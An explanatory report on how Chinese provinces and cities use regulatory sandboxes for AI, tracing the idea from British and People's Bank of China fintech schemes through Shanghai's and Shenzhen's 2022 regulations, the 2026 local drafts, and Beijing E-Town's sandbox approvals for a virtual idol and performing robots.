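# Regulatory sandboxes for AI in China's provinces and cities

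## What a regulatory sandbox is and how China came to use it

A regulatory sandbox (监管沙盒) is a supervised trial of a new product, limited in time, place or users, in which an authority relaxes or adapts some of the usual rules. British financial regulators developed the idea in 2015 and opened a scheme in 2016. China's central bank started its own version for financial technology at the end of 2019, and Chinese provinces and cities have since adopted the idea for AI. Shanghai included sandboxes in Article 65 of its 2022 AI regulation. By 2026, Beijing E-Town, a development zone with its own approval authority, was running a sandbox that admitted AI performers and robots. These local efforts are subject to national law, including the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023.

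Chinese officials justify such trials by a principle they call inclusive and prudent supervision (包容审慎监管), which gives a new industry room to develop while the state guards against serious risks. The British justification was more commercial. *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a feasibility report by the Financial Conduct Authority to the Treasury, argued that uncertainty about rules delays new products and puts off investors. It gave figures of about a third more time to reach the market and company valuations about 15% lower. These came from medical technology and biopharmaceuticals, so they are weak evidence about finance and even weaker evidence about robots.

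### The parts of a sandbox

Nabil (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes regulatory sandboxes as government-run programmes in which firms offer new products for a limited period under close supervision, often with guidance, faster registration or a waiver. Such a sandbox needs an eligible firm; a rule that blocks the product or does not fit it; limits on time, place and users; an authority that watches the trial; and a decision at the end.

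In a hypothetical case, a city's food rules require every licensed kitchen to have a trained person on the premises. A company has built a kiosk in which a robot cooks noodles with nobody inside, so it cannot get a licence, however clean the kiosk is. The company applies to the city for admission (入盒), the decision that lets a product into the sandbox. The city suspends the staffing requirement for six months at three kiosks in one office park, and only for customers who know they are eating at a trial. Inspectors receive the temperature logs every day and can shut a kiosk immediately. The trial ends with a decision called exit (出盒), after which the company gets an ordinary licence on new terms, changes the machine and tries again, or removes the kiosks.

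This would be a standing exemption for one company without the exit decision, and an ordinary noodle business under unusually close watch without the staffing rule. The second case matters because China's financial sandbox came close to it.

### One word for three arrangements

In the strictest sense of the word, firms in a sandbox obtain what the OECD describes as a waiver from specific legal provisions or compliance processes. British law allowed the FCA to waive or modify one of its own rules for a firm if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and if the waiver did not harm the FCA's objectives. The FCA could not waive requirements that came from European Union law, which then bound Britain. Similarly, a Chinese city that runs a sandbox under national rules can waive only the requirements it has the power to waive.

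Sometimes there is nothing to waive because a product falls between licence categories or no official knows which permit it needs. The authority then creates a temporary path, with conditions, so that the product can operate while regulators learn what a proper rule would look like. Beijing E-Town's sandbox approval (沙盒审批) follows this pattern, with supervised trial operation first and an ordinary permit only after the trial.

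Engineers also use "sandbox" for a sealed technical environment where software can run without affecting anything real. The FCA proposed this kind too, as a "virtual sandbox", a shared space, perhaps in the cloud, where firms could test products on public or donated data without entering the market. Customers can't lose money in such a test and regulators don't have to relax any rules, but a good result doesn't give the firm permission to sell anything. When a Chinese city announces a "sandbox", it may mean a data centre with test sets or the suspension of a licensing rule, so it helps to check which.

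Some British tools removed a firm's fear of later punishment without waiving any rules. The FCA could give the firm individual guidance on how a rule applied to its test, or a letter promising not to take enforcement action over the test. It would issue such a letter only if it was reasonably satisfied that the test broke no requirement, and customers kept their right to sue.

### From London to the People's Bank of China

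The British scheme opened for applications in June 2016. A firm sent in a proposal, and the FCA checked it against five criteria: whether the product served the financial sector, was really new, offered consumers an identifiable benefit and needed a sandbox, and whether the firm had prepared enough. They then agreed on the legal tool, the size of the test, the measures of success and the safeguards. After the test, the firm wrote a final report, the FCA reviewed it, and the firm decided whether to offer the product outside the sandbox. An unlicensed start-up could receive an authorisation restricted to testing and later apply to have the restrictions lifted.

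The FCA received 146 applications for the first two cohorts and supported 50 firms, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. Safeguards varied from test to test and included extra capital, attempts to break into the firm's systems, and a qualified adviser checking an algorithm's advice.

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, announced its pilot in Beijing on 5 December 2019. The bank wanted to guide licensed financial institutions in applying information technology, on the precondition that they complied with the law and protected consumers, according to Xinhua's *China's central bank starts pilot regulation on fintech in Beijing* (2019). The restriction to licensed institutions and the precondition both depart from the British model. Li Wei, who headed the central bank's technology department, explained that Britain admitted unlicensed companies and let them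 obtain a licence after testing, while China accepted only applicants that already held one, as Tang (2019) reported in *Unlike UK's Regulatory Sandbox, China's Is Only for Licensed Firms, PBOC Says*. Victor Ho, a lawyer at Allen & Overy quoted in Asian Legal Business' *First in Fintech*, added that a product leaving the Chinese sandbox would face the same regulation as any other financial product.

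The entry rule soon loosened, at least on paper. On 26 April 2020 the central bank extended the pilot to six more cities and districts, including Shanghai, and a notice published by the insurer CPIC (2020) named technology companies alongside licensed institutions as possible applicants. In one of the early Shanghai filings, Shanghai Jujun Technology, which had no financial licence, applied jointly with the Shanghai branch of the state-owned bank ICBC. Jujun supplied a system that tracked goods pledged against loans, using sensors, blockchain records and machine learning to warn the bank of trouble. ICBC did the lending, which was the licensed activity.

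The public declaration that the two companies filed, Shanghai Jujun Technology and ICBC's *金融科技创新应用声明书* (2020), is also the best evidence of what participants had to disclose. The form asks for:

- the technology, the service and what is new about it
- the expected scale, the users and the service contracts
- a legal assessment and a technical security assessment, with the name of whoever made each
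- the main risks and the measures against them
- arrangements for compensation, emergencies, complaints and exit

This is a lot of information for a bank to publish about an untried product, but the checks behind it were less independent than the layout makes them look. ICBC made the legal assessment and Jujun the technical one, though the applicants also promised that an outside body would certify that the system met the industry's security standard. The trial was also not designed to be small. The applicants expected the platform to serve more than 100 financial institutions and 5,000 businesses, with over one trillion yuan in financial assets.

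China Construction Bank's *金融科技创新应用声明书* (2024), a later and more modest filing from Chongqing, covers a model that sets credit limits for farmers from data on their crops, livestock and land. The bank expected 1,500 users and 200 million yuan in loans. It promised to compensate customers in full for losses that were not their own fault. If the product failed, the bank would end the service, notify customers, take the system offline and clean up the data. Customers could complain to the bank or to the National Internet Finance Association of China, an industry body. The bank's own departments again wrote the legal assessment. They listed the statutes on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and money laundering, along with the lending rules, and concluded that the product complies with all of them.

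So the Chongqing bank received no exemption. It ran a lawful product under extra scrutiny and in public view. The central bank's scheme gave later Chinese sandboxes a procedure, with a declaration at the start, a limited test and a planned exit, but no model for relaxing rules.

The procedure has spread widely. The People's Bank of China's *Annual Report 2024* gives the number of innovative applications whose testing the bank had supported as over 380, but does not make clear whether this is a total since 2019 or a count for the year. It is much more likely to be a running total. The bank's *关于做好数字金融大文章 支持打造“数字中国”深圳样板的实施意见* (2025), a local plan from April 2025, sets a target of nine more tests in Shenzhen by 2027, for a total of 22, which implies that the city, a major financial centre, had only 13 at the time. The securities regulator runs its own pilots in addition to the central bank's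 scheme. They began in Beijing in March 2021 with a first batch of 16 projects, according to People's Daily Online's *Beijing Launches the First Batch of Fintech Innovation Pilot Projects* (2022).

### How AI sandboxes differ between countries

By the time Chinese cities began using sandboxes for AI, other governments had also extended them from finance to AI. *From Static to Agile* (Lü, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how AI sandboxes operate in nine countries and finds that they differ in legal authority, scope and governance.

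Europe has examples of all three. The FCA built its sandbox mostly from powers it already had, whereas the EU's AI Act writes sandboxes into law and requires every member state to set one up or join one. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes these as controlled environments for testing whether a system complies with the Act, so a developer goes in chiefly to learn how to meet the rules. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and in December of that year the Spanish authority published guidance based on the experience. National authorities run the sandboxes, and Marcelin warns that developers may pick the least demanding one. Chinese cities that compete for the same robotics companies could create the same problem.

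Despite these differences, Lü and colleagues see a common cycle of four mechanisms: regulators set broad goals, participants experiment with some independence, supervision produces feedback, and the authorities review the results and adjust. They draw the cycle from experimentalist governance, a theory in which the goals themselves remain open to revision. A sandbox that tests products for years without leading to any rule change has completed only part of the cycle. Lü and colleagues consider AI sandbox design still exploratory and recommend that China build sandboxes sector by sector, with measurable admission criteria.

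### Scenarios and pilot zones

Much of what Chinese governments do to help companies test AI does not involve a sandbox. The most common practice is "scenario opening" (场景开放). A scenario is a bounded real setting, such as a stretch of road or a hospital's booking system, where a company can deploy a technology before it is profitable. In July 2022, six central agencies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology told localities to publish lists of available scenarios. Stokols (2026) writes in *China's Scenario-based Innovation* that the agencies wanted local support for AI to move from handing out policies and projects to offering opportunities.

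Hangzhou's City Brain, launched in 2016, is an early example. The city gave Alibaba access to real intersections, traffic cameras and police systems, which the company used to build a traffic platform. Alibaba earned little from the contracts, and its reward was the access itself. Stokols distinguishes a scenario, in which the state supplies resources like these, from a sandbox, in which it refrains from applying some rules. A hospital that lets a start-up try a diagnostic model on its wards has opened a scenario, but every rule on medical devices still applies.

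A pilot zone (试点区 or 示范区) is a district that the government marks out for trying a policy or technology, and companies that work there share whatever the zone offers. A sandbox applies to a particular product and ends with that product's trial. The two can overlap, because a zone may have special rules in addition to special roads. Stokols notes that Beijing's zone for self-driving cars gave companies years of testing on public streets under legal and political protection. That zone is in Yizhuang, also called Beijing E-Town. The same area has hosted a half marathon for humanoid robots and a sandbox approval scheme, which helps explain why reports confuse zones with sandboxes.

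### Who makes the rules

Whether a local sandbox can waive a rule depends on who issued it. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass national laws, and the State Council, the central government, issues administrative regulations under them. National ministries and agencies add departmental rules (部门规章). For AI, the most important agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It also oversees filing (备案), in which certain services offered to the public must register their algorithms and models.

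Below them, the people's congresses of provinces and cities, or their standing committees, pass local regulations (地方性法规), which apply only in their own territory and may not contradict national laws or administrative regulations. Local governments and the committees that manage development zones carry out the rules, issue many of the permits, and would run a sandbox from day to day.

Luo and Hong, legal scholars in China, argue in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI* for exemptions with clear limits on time, setting and type of user. To give these exemptions legal force, they call for a decision by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, or for a national AI law that includes the sandbox. They prefer either option to experimental legislation inside a reform pilot zone. If they are right, a city acting alone can do little more than relax its own requirements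 and rearrange its own permit procedures.

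## What local regulations authorise, from Shanghai in 2022 to the drafts of 2026

Shenzhen passed an AI regulation on 30 August 2022, and Shanghai passed one on 22 September that took effect on 1 October. Of the two, only Shanghai's mentions sandboxes. Yan Rui, who headed the legislative affairs commission of Shanghai's people's congress, said that AI was still taking shape and needed a flexible environment with some room for trial and error (中國財富通, 2022).

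### Article 65 of Shanghai's regulation

The first of Article 65's three paragraphs requires the city government and its departments to write, amend or repeal regulatory rules and standards to keep pace with AI. It also requires them to "explore tier-based governance and sandbox regulation", in the official English version of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022). "Explore" (探索) is a weak verb, and a department that looked into sandboxes and decided against them would have complied. The Chinese text uses it more than a dozen times, for ideas as different as interest subsidies on loans and giving researchers ownership of their inventions.

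The second paragraph sorts products and services by risk. High-risk ones go on a list and face a compliance review based on necessity, legitimacy and controllability. Medium- and low-risk ones need only disclosure beforehand and control afterwards, so that companies can try them out early. The regulation does not define "high risk" or specify what a company must disclose. The sentence that leaves detailed measures to the city government is in this paragraph on risk grading, so it does not clearly oblige the government to write rules for a sandbox.

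Risk grading differs from a sandbox in that it applies to every product in a category for as long as the category exists. The two are easy to confuse because both make it easier for safer or smaller projects to proceed, but a city can have either without the other.

Under the third paragraph, departments may draw up a list of minor violations that they will not punish, and respond with criticism, guidance or a meeting instead. They must do so "in accordance with the law", and the national Administrative Penalty Law already exempts minor violations that the offender corrects in time and that cause no harm. Companies can therefore use the list to learn in advance how officials will apply this existing leniency. A company that benefits has still broken the rule, whereas a sandbox would have changed the rule for that company before it started.

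The robot noodle company imagined earlier could do very little with Article 65. The article does not specify the office that would receive applications, the criteria for admission, the rules that office could waive, the maximum length of a trial or the decision at the end. Other parts of the regulation don't fill these gaps. Article 6 makes the economy and informatization department responsible for the AI sector as a whole, but gives product quality to the market regulator and online content to the cyberspace office. In *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示*, Zhang Guangwei (2024) studied the EU's AI sandboxes and recommended additions to China's, including goals for each sector, clear responsibilities for participants, data protection and a proper exit mechanism, none of which are in Article 65.

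It is unclear whether the city government has issued the detailed measures since 2022, or whether any AI company has entered a sandbox under Article 65. Without further rules, officials can cite the article as a reason to experiment, but companies have no right to a trial.

Article 43 of the same regulation is firmer. It supports tests, demonstrations and trial operation of self-driving vehicles in designated areas and on public roads, including expressways. It also names the three departments that must write the specific rules (economy and informatization, transport, and public security), so a carmaker at least knows whom to ask.

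### The articles around it

Some other articles allow slightly more scope for trials. Article 9 encourages any innovation that national or city rules do not explicitly forbid. It also directs departments to explore a negative list, which would list what is prohibited and allow the rest. Article 48 directs the economy department to build test environments in real settings as part of the city's scenario opening.

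Article 50 makes Pudong New Area, a large district in eastern Shanghai, the place for institutional trials. It mentions commercial self-driving vehicles, AI medical devices, AI-assisted drug development, drones and unmanned ships. For medical devices, though, Article 45 offers companies only guidance on registration and support for entering a national special approval procedure. It does not exempt them from any rules.

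Articles 64 and 67 require departments to carry out security inspections of AI applications and prohibit anyone from offering products that endanger public security, harm users, invade their privacy or discriminate against them. The last item in Article 67 prohibits any other act that violates laws, regulations or public morals. Article 65 contains no exception for sandbox trials, so a trial that breached a national statute would also breach Shanghai's regulation.

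### Shenzhen grades risk without a sandbox

The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) commit the city to inclusive and prudent supervision in Article 10 but never mention a sandbox. Article 66 divides AI applications by risk, much as Shanghai does. High-risk applications need an assessment and a risk warning beforehand, while the others need disclosure beforehand and tracking afterwards. The city government was again to write the detailed measures.

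Shenzhen's nearest equivalent to a sandbox is Article 44, which allows companies to try out a product or service through tests, experiments and pilot projects if it meets these conditions:

- it is low-risk
- no national or local standard exists for it yet
- it meets advanced international product standards or specifications
- it does not involve national security, the public interest or citizens' personal safety

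This provision is more useful to a company than Shanghai's sandbox clause in one respect, because it says that such trials "shall be allowed" and gives the conditions. But it deals with a missing standard and does not waive an existing rule. It also sets no time limit, names no supervisor and requires no decision at the end of the trial. The regulation's last condition could exclude many of the products that would benefit most from a sandbox. A delivery robot on a crowded pavement clearly involves personal safety, however well its maker has tested it. Software that sorts invoices would easily meet the condition, but it probably faced few regulatory obstacles anyway.

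The city's official explanation of the regulation calls Article 44 an innovation in product access, built on risk grading. When Shenzhen's people's congress inspected the regulation's enforcement, it found some tendency to publish scenarios without putting enough effort into real applications, according to 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a survey of local AI legislation by the news weekly also known as *Outlook*. The city later adopted the congress's recommendations in its AI policies. The finding concerns scenarios, but authorities could neglect a trial clause in the same way, announcing opportunities that few companies use.

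### Who may depart from national law

The legal scope of a local sandbox depends on the type of regulation behind it. Articles 80 and 81 of the Legislation Law, as amended in 2023, prohibit local regulations from contradicting national law. Article 80 applies to provinces and to cities with provincial rank, including Shanghai. Article 81 applies to other large cities, such as Nanjing and Hangzhou, which must also comply with their province's regulations and obtain the approval of the province's standing committee.

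Article 84 contains the exceptions. Special economic zones are areas that the central government created from 1980 onwards to try out market reforms. Their legislatures can pass regulations for the zone under a national authorisation, and Shanghai's legislature can do the same for Pudong alone. These regulations must follow the constitution and the basic principles of national laws and administrative regulations, but they can vary (变通) particular provisions. Article 101 gives a special economic zone's version priority inside that zone. In the noodle kiosk example, if a State Council regulation required a trained person in every kitchen, Hangzhou could not suspend it, but Shenzhen's legislature might be able to if the change kept to the basic principles of food safety law.

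This difference appears in the opening articles of the two 2022 regulations. In Chinese, Shenzhen's says it is based on the "basic principles" (基本原则) of national laws and administrative regulations, the standard wording for a special economic zone, while Shanghai's says it is based on the laws and regulations themselves. The English translation of Shenzhen's regulation omits "basic principles", which makes the two look legally alike.

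Shenzhen made little use of this power in its AI regulation. Article 12 makes compliance with laws and regulations a condition of promoting AI products, and Article 72 leaves violations to be handled under the Civil Code and national laws on security, personal information and consumer rights. According to the official explanation, no national legislation specifically on AI existed at the time, so Shenzhen had little to depart from.

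Shanghai's Article 50 is part of an ordinary citywide regulation and does not use the Pudong power either. It requires the trials in Pudong to follow national and municipal rules. To relax a national requirement there, the city's legislature would have to pass a separate regulation for Pudong.

### Hangzhou's robot regulation

Hangzhou adopted the sandbox idea in a law on embodied intelligent robots, which perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act in the physical world. The city has more than 80% of China's market for four-legged robots and over half of that for humanoid ones, according to China Daily's *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou*.

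*杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）*, which Hangzhou published for comment, would direct the government to explore risk grading and a sandbox mechanism for robots, depending on their level of intelligence and their use. It would also create an "observation period" (观察期) for enforcement, during which officials would begin with reminders, warnings, guidance and meetings, provided that public safety, data security and consumer rights were protected. Unlike Shanghai's no-penalty list, which covers particular kinds of violation, the observation period would be defined by time, although the draft did not specify its length.

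The draft still would not have guaranteed a company protection from punishment, because it stated only that officials "may" grant an observation period and should try softer measures first. Another clause required everyone who develops, makes or uses these robots to obey national laws on AI and robots and to meet mandatory technical standards. The British FCA's no-action letters gave firms more certainty.

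Hangzhou's legislature reviewed a draft on 28 October 2025. eHangzhou's *Hangzhou to introduce China's first local legislation on embodied intelligent robots* described plans for pilot applications in factories, public services and city management, and for a coding system to track each robot throughout its life. In a sandbox, such a system would help inspectors identify which machines are in a trial and find out what happened to them afterwards.

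The legislature adopted the regulation on 29 December 2025, and the city implemented it in May 2026, according to eHangzhou's *Hangzhou's AI industry gains momentum* (2026). It is unclear whether the final text includes the sandbox clause and the observation period. China Daily highlights a legal definition of embodied robots and support for research, pilot testing and data access, and the version of its report on Hangzhou's news site adds first-use trials and government procurement. Procurement gives the maker of an untried robot a first customer, but it does not exempt the maker from any rules.

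### The drafts of 2026

Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told 瞭望 that in 2022 legislators mainly wanted to help the industry get started, and the public had not yet heard of large models. The drafts of 2026 are stricter. They combine obligations that national agencies have introduced since then, including safety assessments, ethics reviews, algorithm filing and labels on AI-generated content. They also keep the risk grading from Shenzhen and Shanghai, but emphasise how people use a product more.

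Two of the drafts, from Nanjing and Hangzhou, add a trial clause. According to the magazine 瞭望, they provide for limited-scope pilot verification of new technologies and business models that are highly innovative but whose risks are still uncertain. The magazine describes this as turning the local practice of sandbox supervision into law.

This clause solves a problem that risk grading creates. Officials need evidence to label a product as high, medium or low risk, and a really new product has none. Suppose a company builds a robot that learns household chores by watching its owner. If officials call it high risk, it may never reach a home, and if they call it low risk, thousands of families may be exposed to dangers that nobody has identified. A trial in twenty homes would produce the accident records officials need to choose a category. Dong Yulan, who runs the AI division of Hangzhou's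 development and reform commission, told 瞭望 that the level of supervision should depend on the setting, the level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment, and should change with circumstances.

Nanjing and Hangzhou define more precisely than Shanghai which products a trial is for, and they authorise only trials of limited scope. But the summary of the clauses does not specify who decides that a risk is uncertain, who sets the limits or whether any rule is relaxed during the trial. If no rule is relaxed, these trials would resemble the central bank's scheme.

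瞭望 attributes the trial clause only to these two drafts. The table gives the stage each draft had reached by mid-October 2026 and the later steps scheduled.

| Draft | Stage | Relevant provisions reported | Power to vary national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing | First reading in June | Limited trials where risk is uncertain | No |
| Hangzhou | Public comment over, first reading still to come | Limited trials where risk is uncertain | No |
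| Jiangsu province | First reading in July, second planned for November | Safety duties for generative AI providers | No |
| Guangdong province | Public comment held, first reading still to come | No trial clause reported | No |
| Guangzhou | Third reading and vote planned for October | Inclusive, prudent and graded supervision | No |
| Suzhou | First reading held | Use of AI in named fields, such as self-driving | No |
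| Wuxi | First reading held | Safety duties for generative AI providers | No |
| Xiamen | First reading in August | Inclusive, prudent and graded supervision | Yes, as a special economic zone |

Nanjing and Hangzhou have written trial clauses but lack the power to vary national law, so they could relax only requirements that the city itself controls. Xiamen could depart from national provisions within limits, but Cai Mianmian's report on the first reading of its draft AI industry regulations, *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (2026), describes only graded, inclusive and prudent supervision, not a trial clause.

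This limit also applies to the copyright proposal in Hangzhou's draft. *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (黄, 2026) reports that the draft proposes a flexible supervision mechanism that would moderately extend the fair use of copyrighted material in training data. Copyright comes from national law, so a city cannot make an infringing copy lawful. At most, Hangzhou could tell its officials to enforce copyright less strictly for certain uses, but a publisher could still sue.

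Nanjing seems more concerned with getting new products into use than with the trial clause. The city's industry department complained that many new products had no suitable setting for use, according to *南京立法护航AI“一人公司”创新创业* (余, 徐 and 肖, 2026). The draft responds with government purchases of innovative products and support for commercial self-driving pilots. Some of those consulted also wanted more control. Tang Weihua, an executive and a deputy to the city's people's congress, asked for a municipal ethics committee to review major public projects before they start. An official quoted in Zheng Xinyu's report in China City News (2026) wanted the 62-article draft to clarify who holds which powers and duties in prudent supervision and safety governance, which a trial clause needs to make clear if companies are to use it.

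Guangzhou's revised draft would set up a centre to help companies comply by assisting with algorithm and model filing, testing and technical adaptation, according to Cao Ziwei and Guo Siqi's *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026). It would also prohibit self-driving and medical applications that lack an effective way to intervene for safety. Guangzhou's draft was the furthest along in the autumn, and Yicai's *广州拟立法促进人工智能发展* (2026) reported plans for a final vote in October.

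Jiangsu's timetable is slower. The standing committee of the provincial people's congress planned a second reading in November, and the full congress is due to vote in early 2027, according to *事关江苏人工智能产业发展，省人大常委会征集意见建议* (Wan Chengyuan, 2026). The debate has focused on expensive computing power, poor data and a shortage of talent. Chen Yuefei's report on the first reading (2026) also quotes Cai Jianfeng, head of the province's industry department, on the need for local law to regulate the industry in an orderly way.

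Nanjing and Hangzhou would still need provincial approval after their legislatures voted. For example, Hangzhou's regulation on connected vehicles (2024) passed the city legislature on 29 December 2023, received approval from Zhejiang's standing committee three months later, and took effect on 1 May 2024. Hangzhou's AI draft had not had its first reading by mid-October 2026, so trials under it are very unlikely to begin before 2027.

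## How a product enters, is tested and leaves: Beijing E-Town and Chengdu

While Nanjing and Hangzhou wait for their legislatures, Beijing E-Town has been admitting products to a sandbox since June 2026 under a work plan (工作方案), an administrative document the zone issued itself. The plan applies only to permits that the zone's management committee can already grant, so it changes how the committee uses its authority without adding to it.

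Applicants must also be in Yizhuang New Town, the wider area around the original zone. In about 165 square kilometres of it that the city added later, the committee's powers cover only the companies and parks on a white list, according to Beijing's *新扩区域“白名单”企业、园区(区域)纳入规则及首批名单* (2025). The first list had 51 entries, and the committee must consult the governments of Tongzhou and Daxing districts before adding more. Robot companies a few streets apart could therefore have different chances of using the sandbox.

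The plan sets out a general procedure and allows separate schemes for particular fields. E-Town started with paid performances by robots and digital humans (computer-generated characters that sing, act or talk to an audience).

### Yuri's route through the sandbox

The first product in the sandbox was Yuri (尤栗), an AI virtual idol with more than a million followers. Its owner, Beijing Guyu Qiushi Business Technology, had worked with well-known brands and taken Yuri to the Boao Forum, an annual political and business conference. But the company could not get approval for Yuri to perform in commercial shows, because no permit procedure existed for digital performers. Cao Zheng's *新质生产力“沙盒审批”率先在亦庄落地* (2026), published in Beijing Daily, gives the fullest account of the steps in the sandbox process.

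A company first applies for admission. Officials look at its credit record, how novel the project is, who owns the intellectual property, how stable the technology is and how well the company can control risks. For a performance, the company must also prove the character's identity and ownership, pass a content-safety review of the large model behind it, and show that it can manage problems at the venue. Ownership is a bigger issue here than for a human singer because a rival with the same files could put an identical Yuri on another stage. The content review addresses the risk that a model answering a live audience may produce sentences nobody has checked.

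Officials from the relevant departments and industry experts then conduct a conformity review (符合性审查). They judge whether the project complies with the rules, has controllable risks, suits the industry and is new, and then decide whether to admit it.

On 11 June 2026, E-Town gave the company an admission certificate and a "digital artist card" (数字艺人卡) for Yuri. The zone had issued the plan that month, so the first admission came at most ten days later. It is more likely that officials had examined the company beforehand than that the review was very quick, because Yuri was already an official "digital resident" of E-Town and held an identity certificate from the zone.

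After admission, the company must write a trial plan and can begin the trial only when reviewers approve it. The company still has no ordinary permit, as Li Jia explained in *三企业获具身机器人演出准入证明* (2026), and can operate only within a limited area and period. Every digital human or robot needs a safety officer throughout each show. The company must also keep data and report to the authorities in real time, according to Hua Ling's *北京经开区“沙盒审批”助力新兴产业合规发展* (2026).

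Officials check for risks at set points during the trial. They order an immediate stop if they find a serious safety hazard or if the trial cannot achieve the expected results, even when the product is harmless.

The company can apply for an exit review once it has completed the tasks in its plan and achieved the expected results, with no safety accidents or disputes over compliance. Several departments jointly verify the results and, if satisfied, issue an ordinary commercial performance permit.

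These conditions make sense for granting a permit but suit an experiment poorly, because a company that reports a fall or a complaint may not qualify for exit. It therefore has a reason to choose easy shows and leave small faults unreported. Live monitoring reduces this problem only for faults that a camera or sensor can detect. Press accounts of the plan give no maximum length for a trial, no minimum number of shows and no way to appeal against a termination.

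E-Town probably borrowed much of this procedure from the national market regulator's sandbox for special equipment, a legal category that includes boilers, lifts and pressure vessels. The regulator's *特种设备安全沙盒监管实施方案（试行）* (2025) also provides for an application, a conformity review, a sandbox trial, an expert review and a permit decision. Both schemes admit products that depart from current technical specifications or that no specification covers. The national regulator writes the safety specifications for special equipment, so it can decide when a new design may depart from them, whereas E-Town's committee issues performance permits but does not write the national rules on performances.

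### What E-Town relaxed

E-Town's definition of sandbox approval allows exemptions. Li's earlier report, *数字艺人获颁“沙盒审批”证明* (2026), describes the mechanism as simplifying approval and temporarily relaxing some rules. But neither Li nor Cao identifies a specific rule that officials lifted for Yuri.

*具身机器人演出有了“入场凭证”* (Han Wenyun, Yue Xiaoqiao and Huangfu Lingyu, 2026) cites Huang Hai of E-Town's administrative approval bureau as saying that performance rules had mainly been about human performers. Robot companies did not know what would count as compliance, and officials had no basis for judging them. The new scheme brings machines into a permit system designed for people by letting officials treat robots and digital humans as performers (演职人员), as Hua reported.

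So E-Town mainly provided a way to get a permit. The noodle kiosk was exempt from a staffing rule, but E-Town required the robot band to have a safety officer for each robot, which a human band would not need. E-Town's announcement *全国首个具身机器人演出“沙盒审批”试点落地北京经开区* (2026) quotes a representative of one robot company, who said admission brought clearer rules and fuller responsibility for safety and operations, not lower requirements.

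Companies still seem to value the arrangement. Zhao Hanqing, who founded Yuri's company, told Cao that businesses are less afraid of rules than of not knowing where the rules are. Zhu Dehang, a co-founder of the robot company Shouxing Technology, made a similar point in Wu Tingting's *全国首个，具身机器人演出“试错空间”落地北京经开区* (2026). Zhu said that companies had been unsure about content review, performance qualifications and venue management before the sandbox, and could now invest more in shows. The zone had just admitted both founders' companies, and companies it turned away might describe the process differently.

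### Three robot companies

The second round came on 20 August 2026, when E-Town gave admission certificates to three companies at the World Robot Conference:

- Shouxing Technology (首形科技), for a highly lifelike humanoid that dances and interacts with the audience
- Zhongke Huiling (中科慧灵), for the CASBOT BAND, four full-size humanoids that play real instruments
- Akapani Robotics (阿卡帕尼), for dance routines by G1 robots from the manufacturer Unitree, with more than 20 custom sequences

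E-Town monitors robots differently from on-screen characters because robots can fall off a stage or hit somebody. At fixed venues, an electronic fence keeps each robot inside the performance area. A monitoring system, which went live the same day, combines each robot's location, venue video and operating data, and automatically warns officials when something looks wrong. It also links each robot to a company and a named safety officer, which should make it easier to establish who is responsible after an accident.

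At launch the system covered 7 robots and 14 safety officers, and had 16 remote cameras. E-Town said it could follow 16 shows at once, which is the capacity of the equipment, not a count of shows held. Seven robots could not appear in 16 places at the same time, and four of them presumably belong to the band. If so, the two other companies had three robots between them, and Akapani's formation dancing involved two at most.

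Even with a certificate, a company has to notify the monitoring platform of each show, and officials review the plan and the content, Han and colleagues reported. The admission review also considers whether the company has a long-term development plan. That may help officials avoid spending time on firms that will soon go out of business, but it has little to do with whether a robot is safe.

### Results so far, and Beijing's data sandbox

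The robots had begun performing by early November 2026, according to Han and colleagues. There was still no public record of an exit, a termination, an accident or an evaluation for either Yuri or the robots, so it is unclear whether the last step, moving to an ordinary permit, works. The ordinary rules did not fit robots in the first place, and someone will have to decide whether a robot still needs a safety officer and a live video feed after it exits.

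E-Town has been quick to claim success. Li's August report said the trial with Yuri had produced mature experience, only ten weeks after it was admitted. On the day the first robots entered the sandbox, an official from the approval bureau announced plans to extend the approach to robots in industry, commercial services, welfare and public administration. A few supervised concerts would be poor evidence for most of these uses. A robot on a stage follows a rehearsed routine behind a fence, whereas one that helps an elderly person out of bed has to touch someone who may move unexpectedly.

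Before Yuri's project, media reports in 2024 described a sandbox at an AI data training base in E-Town, but there is no clear public evidence of what rules it relaxed or what it achieved. In its digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, Beijing says it wants to expand an "AI data sandbox". The plan mentions it in a section on data markets, next to a platform where companies can get data, computing power and models in one place. This data sandbox is closer to the FCA's virtual sandbox than to E-Town's permits.

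The plan commits the city to local AI legislation, inclusive and prudent supervision, and a test range for attacking and defending models, but it contains no regulatory sandbox for AI products. It also aims to deploy at least 100,000 robots in manufacturing, city management and everyday services. Officials cannot review every appearance by that many robots, so they will need general rules if E-Town's approach is to be useful for the rollout.

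### Chengdu tries out the rule first

Chengdu's measures to promote the AI industry took effect on 1 September 2026 as China's first local government rule (地方政府规章) on AI. A city government issues such a rule without a vote in the people's congress. The measures have 36 articles on research, applications, resources and governance, according to Liu Xia's *全国首个人工智能地方政府规章《成都市促进人工智能产业发展办法》正式实施* (2026). Liu describes supervision by government, industry bodies, companies and the public, but no process for admitting products to a sandbox, testing them there or ending the trial.

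Chengdu therefore has no procedure to compare step by step with Beijing's. A developer with a singing robot could learn from E-Town's plan which office to approach and what to bring. Chengdu officially supports embodied robots but, as far as published accounts show, has no special route to a performance permit.

An official from the city's economy and informatization bureau told Liu that Chengdu chose a government rule because it is quicker to write and easier to correct as the industry changes. After two years, the city can ask for a local regulation to replace it. The Legislation Law is stricter, because a city that uses a government rule when conditions are not yet ripe for a regulation must go to the legislature after two years if it wants to keep the administrative measures. Chengdu is in effect running a trial of the rule, with a possible deadline in September 2028, but this trial gives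 individual companies no exemption.

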